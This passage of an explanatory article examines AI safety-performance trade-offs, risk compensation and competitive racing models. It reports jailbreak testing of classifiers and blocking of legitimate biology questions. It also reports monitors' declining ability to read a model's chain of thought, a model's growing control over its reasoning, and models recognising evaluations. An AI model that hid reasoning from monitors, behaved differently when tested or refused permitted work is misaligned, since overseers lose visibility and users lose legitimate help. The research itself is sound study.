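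Keeping a dangerous system off the market also does not remove all of its risk. Guest and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable model could cause an accident or enable misuse during training or limited deployment. A safeguard that works only on the released product does not reduce the risk from a more powerful model the company is testing internally. And researchers can't always confine a method to one part of the curve. Dai describes a counterargument from Christiano that aligning current models builds knowledge needed for aligning more capable ones. Work on a medium-performance system may therefore make the withheld system safer too.

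### When a delay protects less

The exponential curve is a special case because safety falls at a constant proportional rate as performance rises. On many other curves, that rate increases with performance. A delay then moves the developer to an earlier, less steep part of the curve, where the next increase in performance reduces safety by a smaller proportion than before, so the developer raises performance somewhat.

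For example, in the invented table of outward shifts near the beginning, safety falls by ten points per unit of performance after performance 2. A developer with k = 4 would choose performance 4 on the original curve, with 80% safety. Delaying the trade-off by one unit raises safety at performance 4 to 90%, but the developer moves to performance 4.5, with 85% safety, and gives up half of the safety gain. The softening in that table also raises safety at performance 4 to 90%, but if the straight line continues, the developer moves to performance 9 and safety falls to 65%.

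Trammell's curve with a gradual start, P = 1 − C²/S, gives a similar result. With S = 5 and k = 1, the developer chooses performance 1 and has 80% safety. If the whole curve moves one unit to the right, the developer uses most of that delay to increase performance, to about 1.8, but safety still rises to 88%.

A delay can't make this kind of developer less safe, whatever the curve, provided that the decline keeps its shape and the developer knows where it begins. The delay has the same effect as a higher k, so the developer never goes further past the start of the decline than it did before. If the delay also makes the decline steeper, a well-informed developer has even more reason to stay near that point.

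The danger is that a developer misjudges the edge of the safe stretch. Suppose that S = 4, k = 1, and the edge is at performance 3. A developer that believes the edge is at 5 deploys performance 5, and its safety is 61% instead of 100%. If it believes the edge is at 6, its safety is 47%, the same as with no delay, and any larger mistake leaves it worse off than before the research. The error is much more dangerous when safety declines steeply. If S were 1 beyond the edge, deploying performance 5 would leave only a 14% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

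A mistake about where the safe stretch ends doesn't always matter. If it ends at performance 1 and the developer thinks it ends at 2, the developer chooses performance 3 either way. The mistake is dangerous only when the developer believes the safe stretch extends beyond the performance it would otherwise have chosen, so a large delay requires more careful testing than a small one.

Guest and colleagues describe how such errors could arise. A developer might train a language model to refuse to give advice on using viruses as weapons, but overlook that it still gives advice on other pathogens. The developer would then treat the model as safe after dealing with only part of the danger. The paper recommends outside audits and a norm that researchers state whether they expect a method to keep working on more capable systems. It also advises developers to provide models through an online interface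 they control, so they can restrict or withdraw a system that turns out to be past the edge.

A developer's capability can also grow past the safe stretch. Take a developer with S = 8, k = 1 and a safe stretch that ends at performance 3. While it can't build anything beyond performance 3, all its systems are safe. Once it can build a system with performance 7, it deploys one, and its safety drops to 61%. That is still better than the 42% it would have without the delay, but after years without an accident, it would have had little warning of the drop. Guest and colleagues worry that society may mistake a temporarily low risk for a generally low one and fail to prepare for more capable systems.

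Continued research may also extend the safe stretch. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold. The firms keep racing indefinitely when risk is low, but not when it is high.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes three things developers need to build advanced AI safely: progress on safety, evaluation of risk and restraint on capability. Research that extends the safe stretch provides only the first. Developers also have to find out where the stretch ends, and hold back there if going further would be too dangerous.

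## What real safeguards cost in performance

Researchers can measure parts of a real trade-off curve by testing a model with and without a safeguard. A safeguard can make the model less capable, make it refuse legitimate requests, or add computation and delay. Researchers need to measure these effects separately, because a safeguard that adds almost no computation can still make a model useless to a biologist whose questions it blocks.

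### Capability lost in safety training

Training language models to refuse harmful requests can make them worse at other tasks. Askell and colleagues first studied this alignment tax in language models in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In 2023 Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was merging the weights of several models, though *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a slight loss remained.

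Researchers later studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three reasoning models, all built from the same ordinary model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two datasets. One had the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, and the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning specific to each question. They then tested the models on 1,000 new harmful prompts and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

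| | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score before safety training | 58.6% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| GPQA score after short refusals | 35.4% | 40.4% | 34.9% |
| GPQA score after SafeChain | 51.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Harmful answers before safety training | 60.4% | 50.7% | 29.5% |
| Harmful answers after short refusals | 0.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers after SafeChain | 30.8% | 42.1% | 30.5% |

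The ordinary model scored 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts, so learning to reason had made all three models more capable and more harmful. Short refusals removed nearly all of the harmful answers from s1.1-32B, but its average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the ordinary model's 40.8%. SafeChain lowered the average only to 56.3% but left the model answering almost a third of the harmful prompts. SafeChain was a bad method for LIMO-32B because it lowered the model's GPQA score by eight points and made it slightly more harmful, which puts the result below the trade-off curve.

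Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had reported that training on it could even improve reasoning on some tests. But when Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on it, the model's scores fell on all three tests. They suspect that safety training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and training on them lowered DeepSeek-32B's GPQA score by only one point. But harmful answers fell by less than nine points, so the training may have changed that model very little.

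Some later methods build on the same idea. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model toward refusing and has it generate its own safety examples, instead of copying them from a larger model. Tests on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models showed a favourable balance between safety and reasoning. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the trade-off to training that teaches a model to memorise safety rules and link them rigidly to refusals. The paper describes a model that can look up the rules when it needs them, and reports better overall performance than the methods used for comparison. Another approach freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the safety training changes the rest.

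Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. The 2025 survey includes an inevitable sacrifice in its definition of the safety tax, and Huang and colleagues think the trade-off seems unavoidable with the training sequence they used. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. The differences between datasets support this later view. One set of 1,000 examples lowered a model's GPQA score by 23 points and another lowered it by seven, so much of the loss probably comes from how the examples teach refusal. The short examples, for instance, may have taught the models to cut their reasoning short on every kind of question.

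The definition of the tax also affects its size. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no fall. By this definition, training that improves both safety and reasoning has no tax, even if the same effort would have improved reasoning more without the safety goal. A developer would count that missed improvement as a loss. The safety training in Huang and colleagues' experiment needed very little computing. It took 10 minutes on eight high-end chips for the short refusals and 15 minutes for SafeChain.

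### Legitimate requests refused

A model can keep all its capability and still become less useful if it refuses requests it should have answered. The problem is hardest for dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. A model trained to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones must either answer fully or refuse.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced this kind of training for GPT-5. During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A seriously harmful answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model therefore learns to leave out the dangerous details and offer general information or a safe alternative.

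Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers scored slightly higher on harmless and dual-use prompts and more than one point higher on malicious prompts.

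The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring. A plain refusal automatically gets a 1 and a refusal with some safety advice gets a 2, though neither is much use to a developer. The small gains on harmless and dual-use prompts are better evidence that performance improved. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones, the new training raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

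OpenAI had also rewritten its rules on what counts as harmful help, so grading by its own rules might have favoured the new approach. Yuan and colleagues therefore had people compare the models without seeing the rules. The reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the new approach improved safety and helpfulness together, although OpenAI tested its own method.

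Developers' reports show that some newer models improve on both safety and helpfulness, while others become safer but less helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how safely models handle harmful requests with how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures, a Pareto improvement. Anthropic reports that, on coding requests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, as one would expect from a stricter setting of the same method.

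Average refusal rates on harmless prompts are now very low. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 0.05% for Claude Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1, with margins of error larger than the rates. The share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 97.27% for Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, so the newer model seems safer, with no detectable increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

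*Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 raised the share to 99.78% but refused 0.23% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The Opus 4.1 figure changed from 0.08% to 0.13%, which suggests that such small rates depend on the test. If the rise for Opus 4.5 is real, it may be because the last harmful requests to get through look the most like harmless ones, so blocking them also blocks more harmless requests.

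### Computing added by classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built for Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, from drawing out dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model wrote the training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

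"Constitutional Classifiers" describes two versions of a system that uses classifiers to block jailbreaks. The first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it used a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. The second version, which covered chemical weapons, greatly reduced both problems. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without classifiers. The second version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

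In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved Anthropic's system in several steps. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but only by using 50% more computing. The next version added a classifier that needed less computing, which checked all traffic first and passed about 10% on to the more demanding one.

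The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already calculates while writing its answer. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the remaining classifier, and the system combines their scores because the two tend to make different mistakes.

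| System | Added computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer checked together | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system outperformed the previous generation on all three measures, which makes it one of the clearest documented outward shifts in AI safety. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system's total computing overhead is roughly 1%. That fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

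In a like-for-like comparison, the new system refuses about a third fewer ordinary requests than the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous generation for their own comparison and found that it refused 0.073% of ordinary requests, while the new system refuses 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final system also refuses slightly more than the version with two classifiers, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals to reduce computation.

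The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it hurts performance less. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who does the testing. No participant in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a field) for the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did.

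A low average refusal rate can hide a large loss of performance in particular fields. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model. For biology questions, that model is Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch and found that an older model, Opus 4.8, took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports both results.

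A small self-published test by seconds0 found a similar pattern. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including all those on high-school biology, but blocked none on mathematics or philosophy. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time, so these results may no longer hold.

Fable 5's safety tax therefore falls mostly on certain subjects. A mathematician loses almost no performance, while a biologist often gets a weaker model for the price of a stronger one. Because some requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused, a developer that counts only refusals will miss part of the lost performance. The cost to the developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from the affected fields.

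### The price of readable reasoning

A monitor, usually another model, can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour before or after that model acts. This safeguard works only if the chain of thought contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can understand. Keeping it readable could reduce performance if a model can reason faster or better while writing down less of its reasoning.

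OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one type of test, OpenAI gives a model a hint and checks whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the hint influenced the answer. Monitors generally do better with longer chains of thought, and Astra's are shorter and sometimes almost empty, which explains most of the decline. When Astra writes more, most of the gap closes, but it remains in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on patients' opinions in health questions.

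A user of Astra can therefore regain some readability by having it reason for longer, which takes more computing and time. The extra time could be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulated test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and needed about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the time difference comes from shorter reasoning. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much keeping reasoning readable reduces performance. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, once with pressure to keep its reasoning readable and once without.

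Part of the loss may come from the model's control over its own chain of thought rather than from length. OpenAI also tested whether models can follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. A model that can do this might also be able to hide incriminating reasoning. On chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is still investigating why this ability grew during Astra's training.

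OpenAI is quite confident that Astra's architecture did not cause this growth. But Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts who fear that other companies will copy and extend the architecture until people can't read the models' reasoning at all. If competitors can gain efficiency this way, any company that keeps its models' reasoning readable will be at a greater disadvantage.

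To compensate for the decline, OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost" that it does not quantify. It also has no current plans to offer a mode in which Astra answers without any reasoning. Astra can do far more in that mode than earlier models could, but a monitor would see only its actions.

Astra may still be safer overall, because it seems to misbehave less often. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools and flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If a monitor missed 10% of Sol's misbehaviour, it would have to miss more than about 21% of Astra's before more of Astra's went undetected. However, a monitor produced these flags, and monitors are generally worse at catching Astra even when they see everything it writes and does, so some of the apparent improvement could be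 misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Training might restore readability with less loss of performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep information about its answer in its chain of thought, without specifying what a monitor will later look for. The researchers tested it on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing it, and the method restored much of the lost monitorability. If it works on the most capable models without making them much slower or weaker, it will improve the trade-off between safety and performance.

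### What shape the measured curve has

Most of these studies compare two methods at one setting each, which can show that the curve has moved outward but not how steep it is. Even when safe completions improve both safety and helpfulness, the new model may still have a trade-off between them. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the strictness of a single method or compare many models that use the best methods available.

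Huang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, with ten models: the ordinary model and nine derived from it. Only some of them are on the curve, because the others are no better than another model in either safety or GPQA score. Four of the models on the curve show its general shape:

| GPQA score | Harmful prompts without a harmful answer | Points of safety lost per extra GPQA point |
|---|---|---|
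| 35.4% | 99.2% | |
| 40.4% | 93.7% | 1.1 |
| 51.5% | 69.2% | 2.2 |
| 58.6% | 39.6% | 4.2 |

Safety falls slowly at first and then faster. The other three models on the curve are within about three points of straight lines between these four. The proportional loss also increases, from about 1% of the remaining safety per GPQA point at the low end to about 8% at the high end, whereas in Trammell's exponential curve it is constant. If real curves bend like this one, a developer would use part of a delay to increase performance, as in the examples where a delay protects less.

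But the curve's shape depends on the scale. A GPQA point may be worth much more to a developer at 58% than at 35%. If so, safety would fall less steeply per unit of value at the high end, and the bend could disappear. The ten models also used only two sets of safety examples, so a better method might have kept the curve flat for longer.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how protection changes with the amount of computing by varying how often the probe calls in the classifier. In their tests on weapons-related prompts, the combination gave more protection than running the classifier on everything, while using one hundredth of the computing. In this case a small amount of computing provides a lot of protection, and using much more is not worthwhile. The trade-off also varies by subject. Classifiers seem to block almost nothing in subjects such as mathematics, so they take little away from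 performance there, while the trade-off in biology is steep. A single curve for the whole model averages over these differences.

All of these measurements use proxies for harm. One of Huang and colleagues' example harmful questions asks for a Spanish swear word, and answering it poses little danger. Sharma and colleagues chose a more serious target, but they measured only whether a model gives detailed answers to questions about weapons. They believe that preventing universal jailbreaks would significantly reduce the risk of attacks, but no test of this kind can confirm that.

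Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising a test in only 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

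Catastrophes are too rare for these methods to measure. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks found no behaviour at its highest severity level, defined as actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, or about 55 cases a day if users ran a million similar tasks daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, OpenAI would need about three million tasks without a case, and the model would have to behave in those tests as it does in real use.

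## What competition does to a safety improvement

A developer has reason to raise performance even without competitors, because performance has value in itself, but a developer with rivals also needs it to beat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Modeling Cooperation regards competition as the key difference between AI and seat belts or bicycle helmets, where risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit.

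### A contest with a shared disaster

Suppose that n developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a performance C, and its chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, T. Every system adds to the danger, and the probability of avoiding a disaster is

P = exp(−T/S)

where S is again the amount of safety work done by outsiders. A disaster destroys the prize, so each developer maximises

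(C/T) × exp(−T/S)

A small increase in C raises the chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/C − 1/T and lowers safety at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops when the two rates are equal. If all developers choose the same performance, then T = n × C and

C = S × (1 − 1/n)

Total performance is S × (n − 1), so safety is

P = exp(−(n − 1))

Safety no longer depends on S, so it stays at 37% with two developers and 14% with three, however much safety work anyone does. A developer with no rivals would win the prize with almost no performance, so all of this risk comes from competition.

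Suppose two developers each have performance 1 at S = 2, which gives 37% safety. If S doubles and neither changes its performance, safety rises to 61%, and each developer has a 30% chance of surviving and winning. But one of them can now increase that chance to 32% by raising its performance to about 1.56, which lowers safety to 53% and its rival's chance to 21%. The rival responds, and both end up at performance 2, with safety back at 37%.

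Each developer now has an 18% chance of surviving and winning, the same as before the improvement. In the single-developer model, the developer at least gained performance that it valued, but here the two developers' increases cancel out. Customers may still benefit from more capable systems, but this calculation doesn't include that benefit.

The result doesn't require developers to be indifferent between a disaster and losing. If losing is better than a disaster by an amount k, safety becomes

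P = exp(−(n − 1)/(1 + n × k))

With two developers and k = 1, the figure is 72%, again for any S. More safety work made a single developer with k = 1 less safe, because the performance it could achieve kept growing relative to k. When two developers compete, the prize stays the same size, so k remains just as important.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a contest in which the least restrained developer alone determines the risk. The performance at which developers can settle depends on the elasticity of survival, which is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when performance rises by 1%. If an improvement raises the performance achievable at every level of safety by the same proportion, each elasticity occurs at a higher performance but the same safety as before. Developers can therefore settle on more capable systems with no gain in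 safety.

### When some of the improvement remains

The result changes if developers reach a performance limit. The table compares a careful pair of developers with a careless pair, both with a limit of 1. The careful pair chooses performance as above, while the careless pair ignores the risk and always goes to the limit.

| Safety work, S | Performance of each careful developer | Safety, careful pair | Safety, careless pair |
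|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 37% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 10 | 1 | 82% | 82% |

This pattern matches two findings that Modeling Cooperation reports from the SPT model. The first is that small improvements may achieve nothing, because total safety rises only once developers have reached the limit. Raising S from 0.5 to 2 quadruples the amount of safety work but doesn't make the careful pair any safer. The second is that improvements help most when developers ignore safety. The same work raises the careless pair's safety from 2% to 37%. The careless pair benefits more only because it was much more dangerous to begin with.

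A delay also survives competition. If the first c0 units of total performance are completely safe, the developers' best choices stay the same as long as they go beyond the safe stretch, and safety is

P = exp(−(n − 1) + c0/S)

With two developers and S = 2, a safe stretch of 1 raises safety from 37% to 61%, and a safe stretch of 2 raises it to 100%. If research doubles both S and c0, safety stays the same. Without a performance limit, safety work raises safety in this contest only if it lengthens the safe stretch by a larger proportion than it softens the decline.

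### When the improvement raises the risk

More safety work never increases risk in this contest, but it can if a different rule determines who wins. Suppose a developer's odds of winning depend on the difference between the two performances instead of their ratio, and each unit of lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. When the two developers are level, extra performance raises a developer's chance of winning at a proportional rate of one half per unit, however capable the systems already are, and lowers safety at a proportional rate of 1/S. If S is below 2, the loss of safety is larger, so both developers stay at zero performance and there is no risk. If S is just above 2, the gain is larger, so both go to the performance limit of 1 and safety drops from 100% to about 37%. At S = 4, safety is still only 61%.

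The developers make this jump only because the safety work also protects systems at the limit. The example therefore meets both of Modeling Cooperation's conditions for a net increase in risk. The group considers it highly unlikely that both would hold in practice.

A similar jump occurs in a model with a different kind of competition. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers that either always follow safety precautions or always ignore them, and the more successful behaviour spreads. Ignoring the precautions makes developers faster, but they may lose everything in a disaster. If they are 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning matters far more than income along the way, ignoring the precautions spreads when the probability of disaster is below about 78%. But whenever that probability is above 33%,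 developers would do better if they all followed the precautions.

In this model, an improvement that lowers the probability of disaster without precautions from 80% to 70% can lead developers to stop taking precautions, which creates a 70% risk that nobody was taking before. A further improvement from 70% to 40% would reduce the risk, because the developers were already ignoring the precautions. Safety work therefore backfires only if it lowers the risk enough that developers stop taking precautions.

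### When developers pay for safety

In the contest above, safety work costs the developers nothing. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer has to buy the computing power that it divides between safety and performance. Their formula for safety has an exponent α for safety spending and an exponent θ that sets the size of the safety tax. Their formula for performance is

p = B × X^β

where X is the computing power spent on performance, and B and β describe how productive that spending is. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and all developers bear a cost if there is a disaster.

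When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes them less safe if and only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that each developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. The extra spending on safety doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but performance also doubles, which divides those odds by 2^θ. The two effects cancel if θ is 1. If θ is 2, the odds halve, which raises the risk of causing a disaster from 1% to about 2% for a developer that started with odds of 99 to 1. Jensen and colleagues checked the rule by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

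The price of computing power has been falling for decades, so the steepness of the trade-off matters even if nobody discovers a new safety method. In this model, a method that brought θ below α/β would have a lasting benefit, because further falls in price would make developers safer.

The same formulas apply when safety spending becomes more productive. Take two identical developers, each with α = 0.5 and odds of 99 to 1, and suppose a new method makes safety spending eight times as effective. If spending stayed the same, the odds would rise to almost 800 to 1. But the developers cut their safety spending to about a quarter to save money, so the odds rise to only about 400 to 1. Each developer's risk falls from 1% to 0.25%, instead of to 0.13%.

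Most of the reduction in risk remains because, at odds of 99 to 1, the cost of computing power limits these developers' performance far more than the danger does. A safer method therefore gives them little reason to increase performance. They respond by doing less safety work themselves, which is crowding out rather than risk compensation.

### Leads and subsidies

Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens if one developer gets cheaper computing power than its rival. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the subsidised developer spends more on performance and its rival still has a realistic chance of winning if it cuts safety to keep up. With a larger subsidy, the rival can hardly compete, so the subsidised developer can win without pushing performance further and can use its cheap computing power for safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes the probability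 of a disaster arbitrarily low.

This result assumes that the prize has a fixed value. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not strictly hold if developers also valued performance for its own sake, as the single developer did. Moderate subsidies are also less promising. In one example, a developer twice as productive as its rival could buy computing power at half price. When the trade-off was steep, subsidising this developer was safer than subsidising its rival or both, but subsidising neither was safest. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests making discounts conditional, for instance on passing a safety audit.

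An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a simple formula for how safe a leading team can be under competition. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

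If everyone knows each team's capability, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses 30% safety. If it chose more, the second team would benefit from taking greater risks to overtake it. With the same lead and half the enmity, the leader chooses 60% safety.

When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety of

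μ/(e × n)

again up to 1, where e is the enmity, n is the number of teams, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams know both capabilities, their risk rises to 67%, because teams that turn out to be closely matched take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues call this a case where information is itself a hazard.

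The formula also implies that a lower safety tax can greatly reduce risk. Suppose a new method halves the score a team must give up for each level of safety. This has the same effect as doubling μ, so the two teams that don't know their capabilities go from 50% safety to 100%. They give up as much score as before, so the whole improvement goes into safety.

The method has this effect because it doubles safety at every level of sacrificed score, as long as safety stays below 100%. Unlike the softening in the exponential contest, this uniform gain gives the teams no new reason to take risks, just as it gives a single developer none.

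### More rivals

In both the exponential contest and the uninformed version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, risk rises with the number of rivals. Polborn finds the opposite for most cases, because a small increase in one developer's performance has less influence on who wins when more developers compete. For an exponential curve, if the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from a disaster, the safest level at which developers can settle has a survival chance of 90% with two developers and 96% with ten. But if the benefit of winning is twice as large as the harm, three developers are slightly less safe than two.

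Developers in Polborn's model can also end up in the worst case, where they all take the maximum risk. If one developer is taking the maximum risk, a rival that holds back gains no safety and only lowers its own chance of winning. This can happen with any number of developers, although Polborn notes that they might avoid it if they moved one after another.

A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), concludes that more rivals do make the outcome more dangerous. It models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed and raises the risk once AGI arrives.

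The two models differ in whose choices create the danger. In the newer model, the risk depends on the choices of the company that wins the race. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) explain in the talk abstract for *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* that a company's haste therefore harms it only if it wins. A company with more rivals is less likely to win, so the prospect of that harm deters it less. In Polborn's earlier model, a developer that goes further than the others raises the risk no matter who wins.

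If the number of companies in the race is above a certain threshold, each would expect to lose from achieving AGI but would race anyway. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Below the threshold, giving each company more resources can make AGI safer, because some go to safety. Above it, more resources make AGI less safe. The extra resources make AGI arrive sooner in both cases.

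Devoting more resources to safety may also achieve little while companies still have an incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an illustrative example in which requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, whereas a coordinated pace lowers it to 4%.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing companies may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait to learn from a competitor's experience. Waiting could make companies slower to take advantage of a new safety method, especially if its weaknesses become visible only after release.

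### A race in the laboratory

These models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

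The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Participants chose Safe almost equally often when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would choose it more often at 90%. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

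The researchers added the 10% group after seeing some of the results. This group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, a small to moderate difference. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics, regressions and discussion all agree on this one.) Lowering the maximum risk from 60% to 10% resembles a large safety improvement, so the difference between those groups suggests partial risk compensation. A player in the 10% group could never face a setback risk above 10%, while a player in the 60% group would exceed that by choosing Unsafe in more than one round in six. Participants in every group chose Unsafe often, so the lower maximum almost certainly left the 10% group safer overall.

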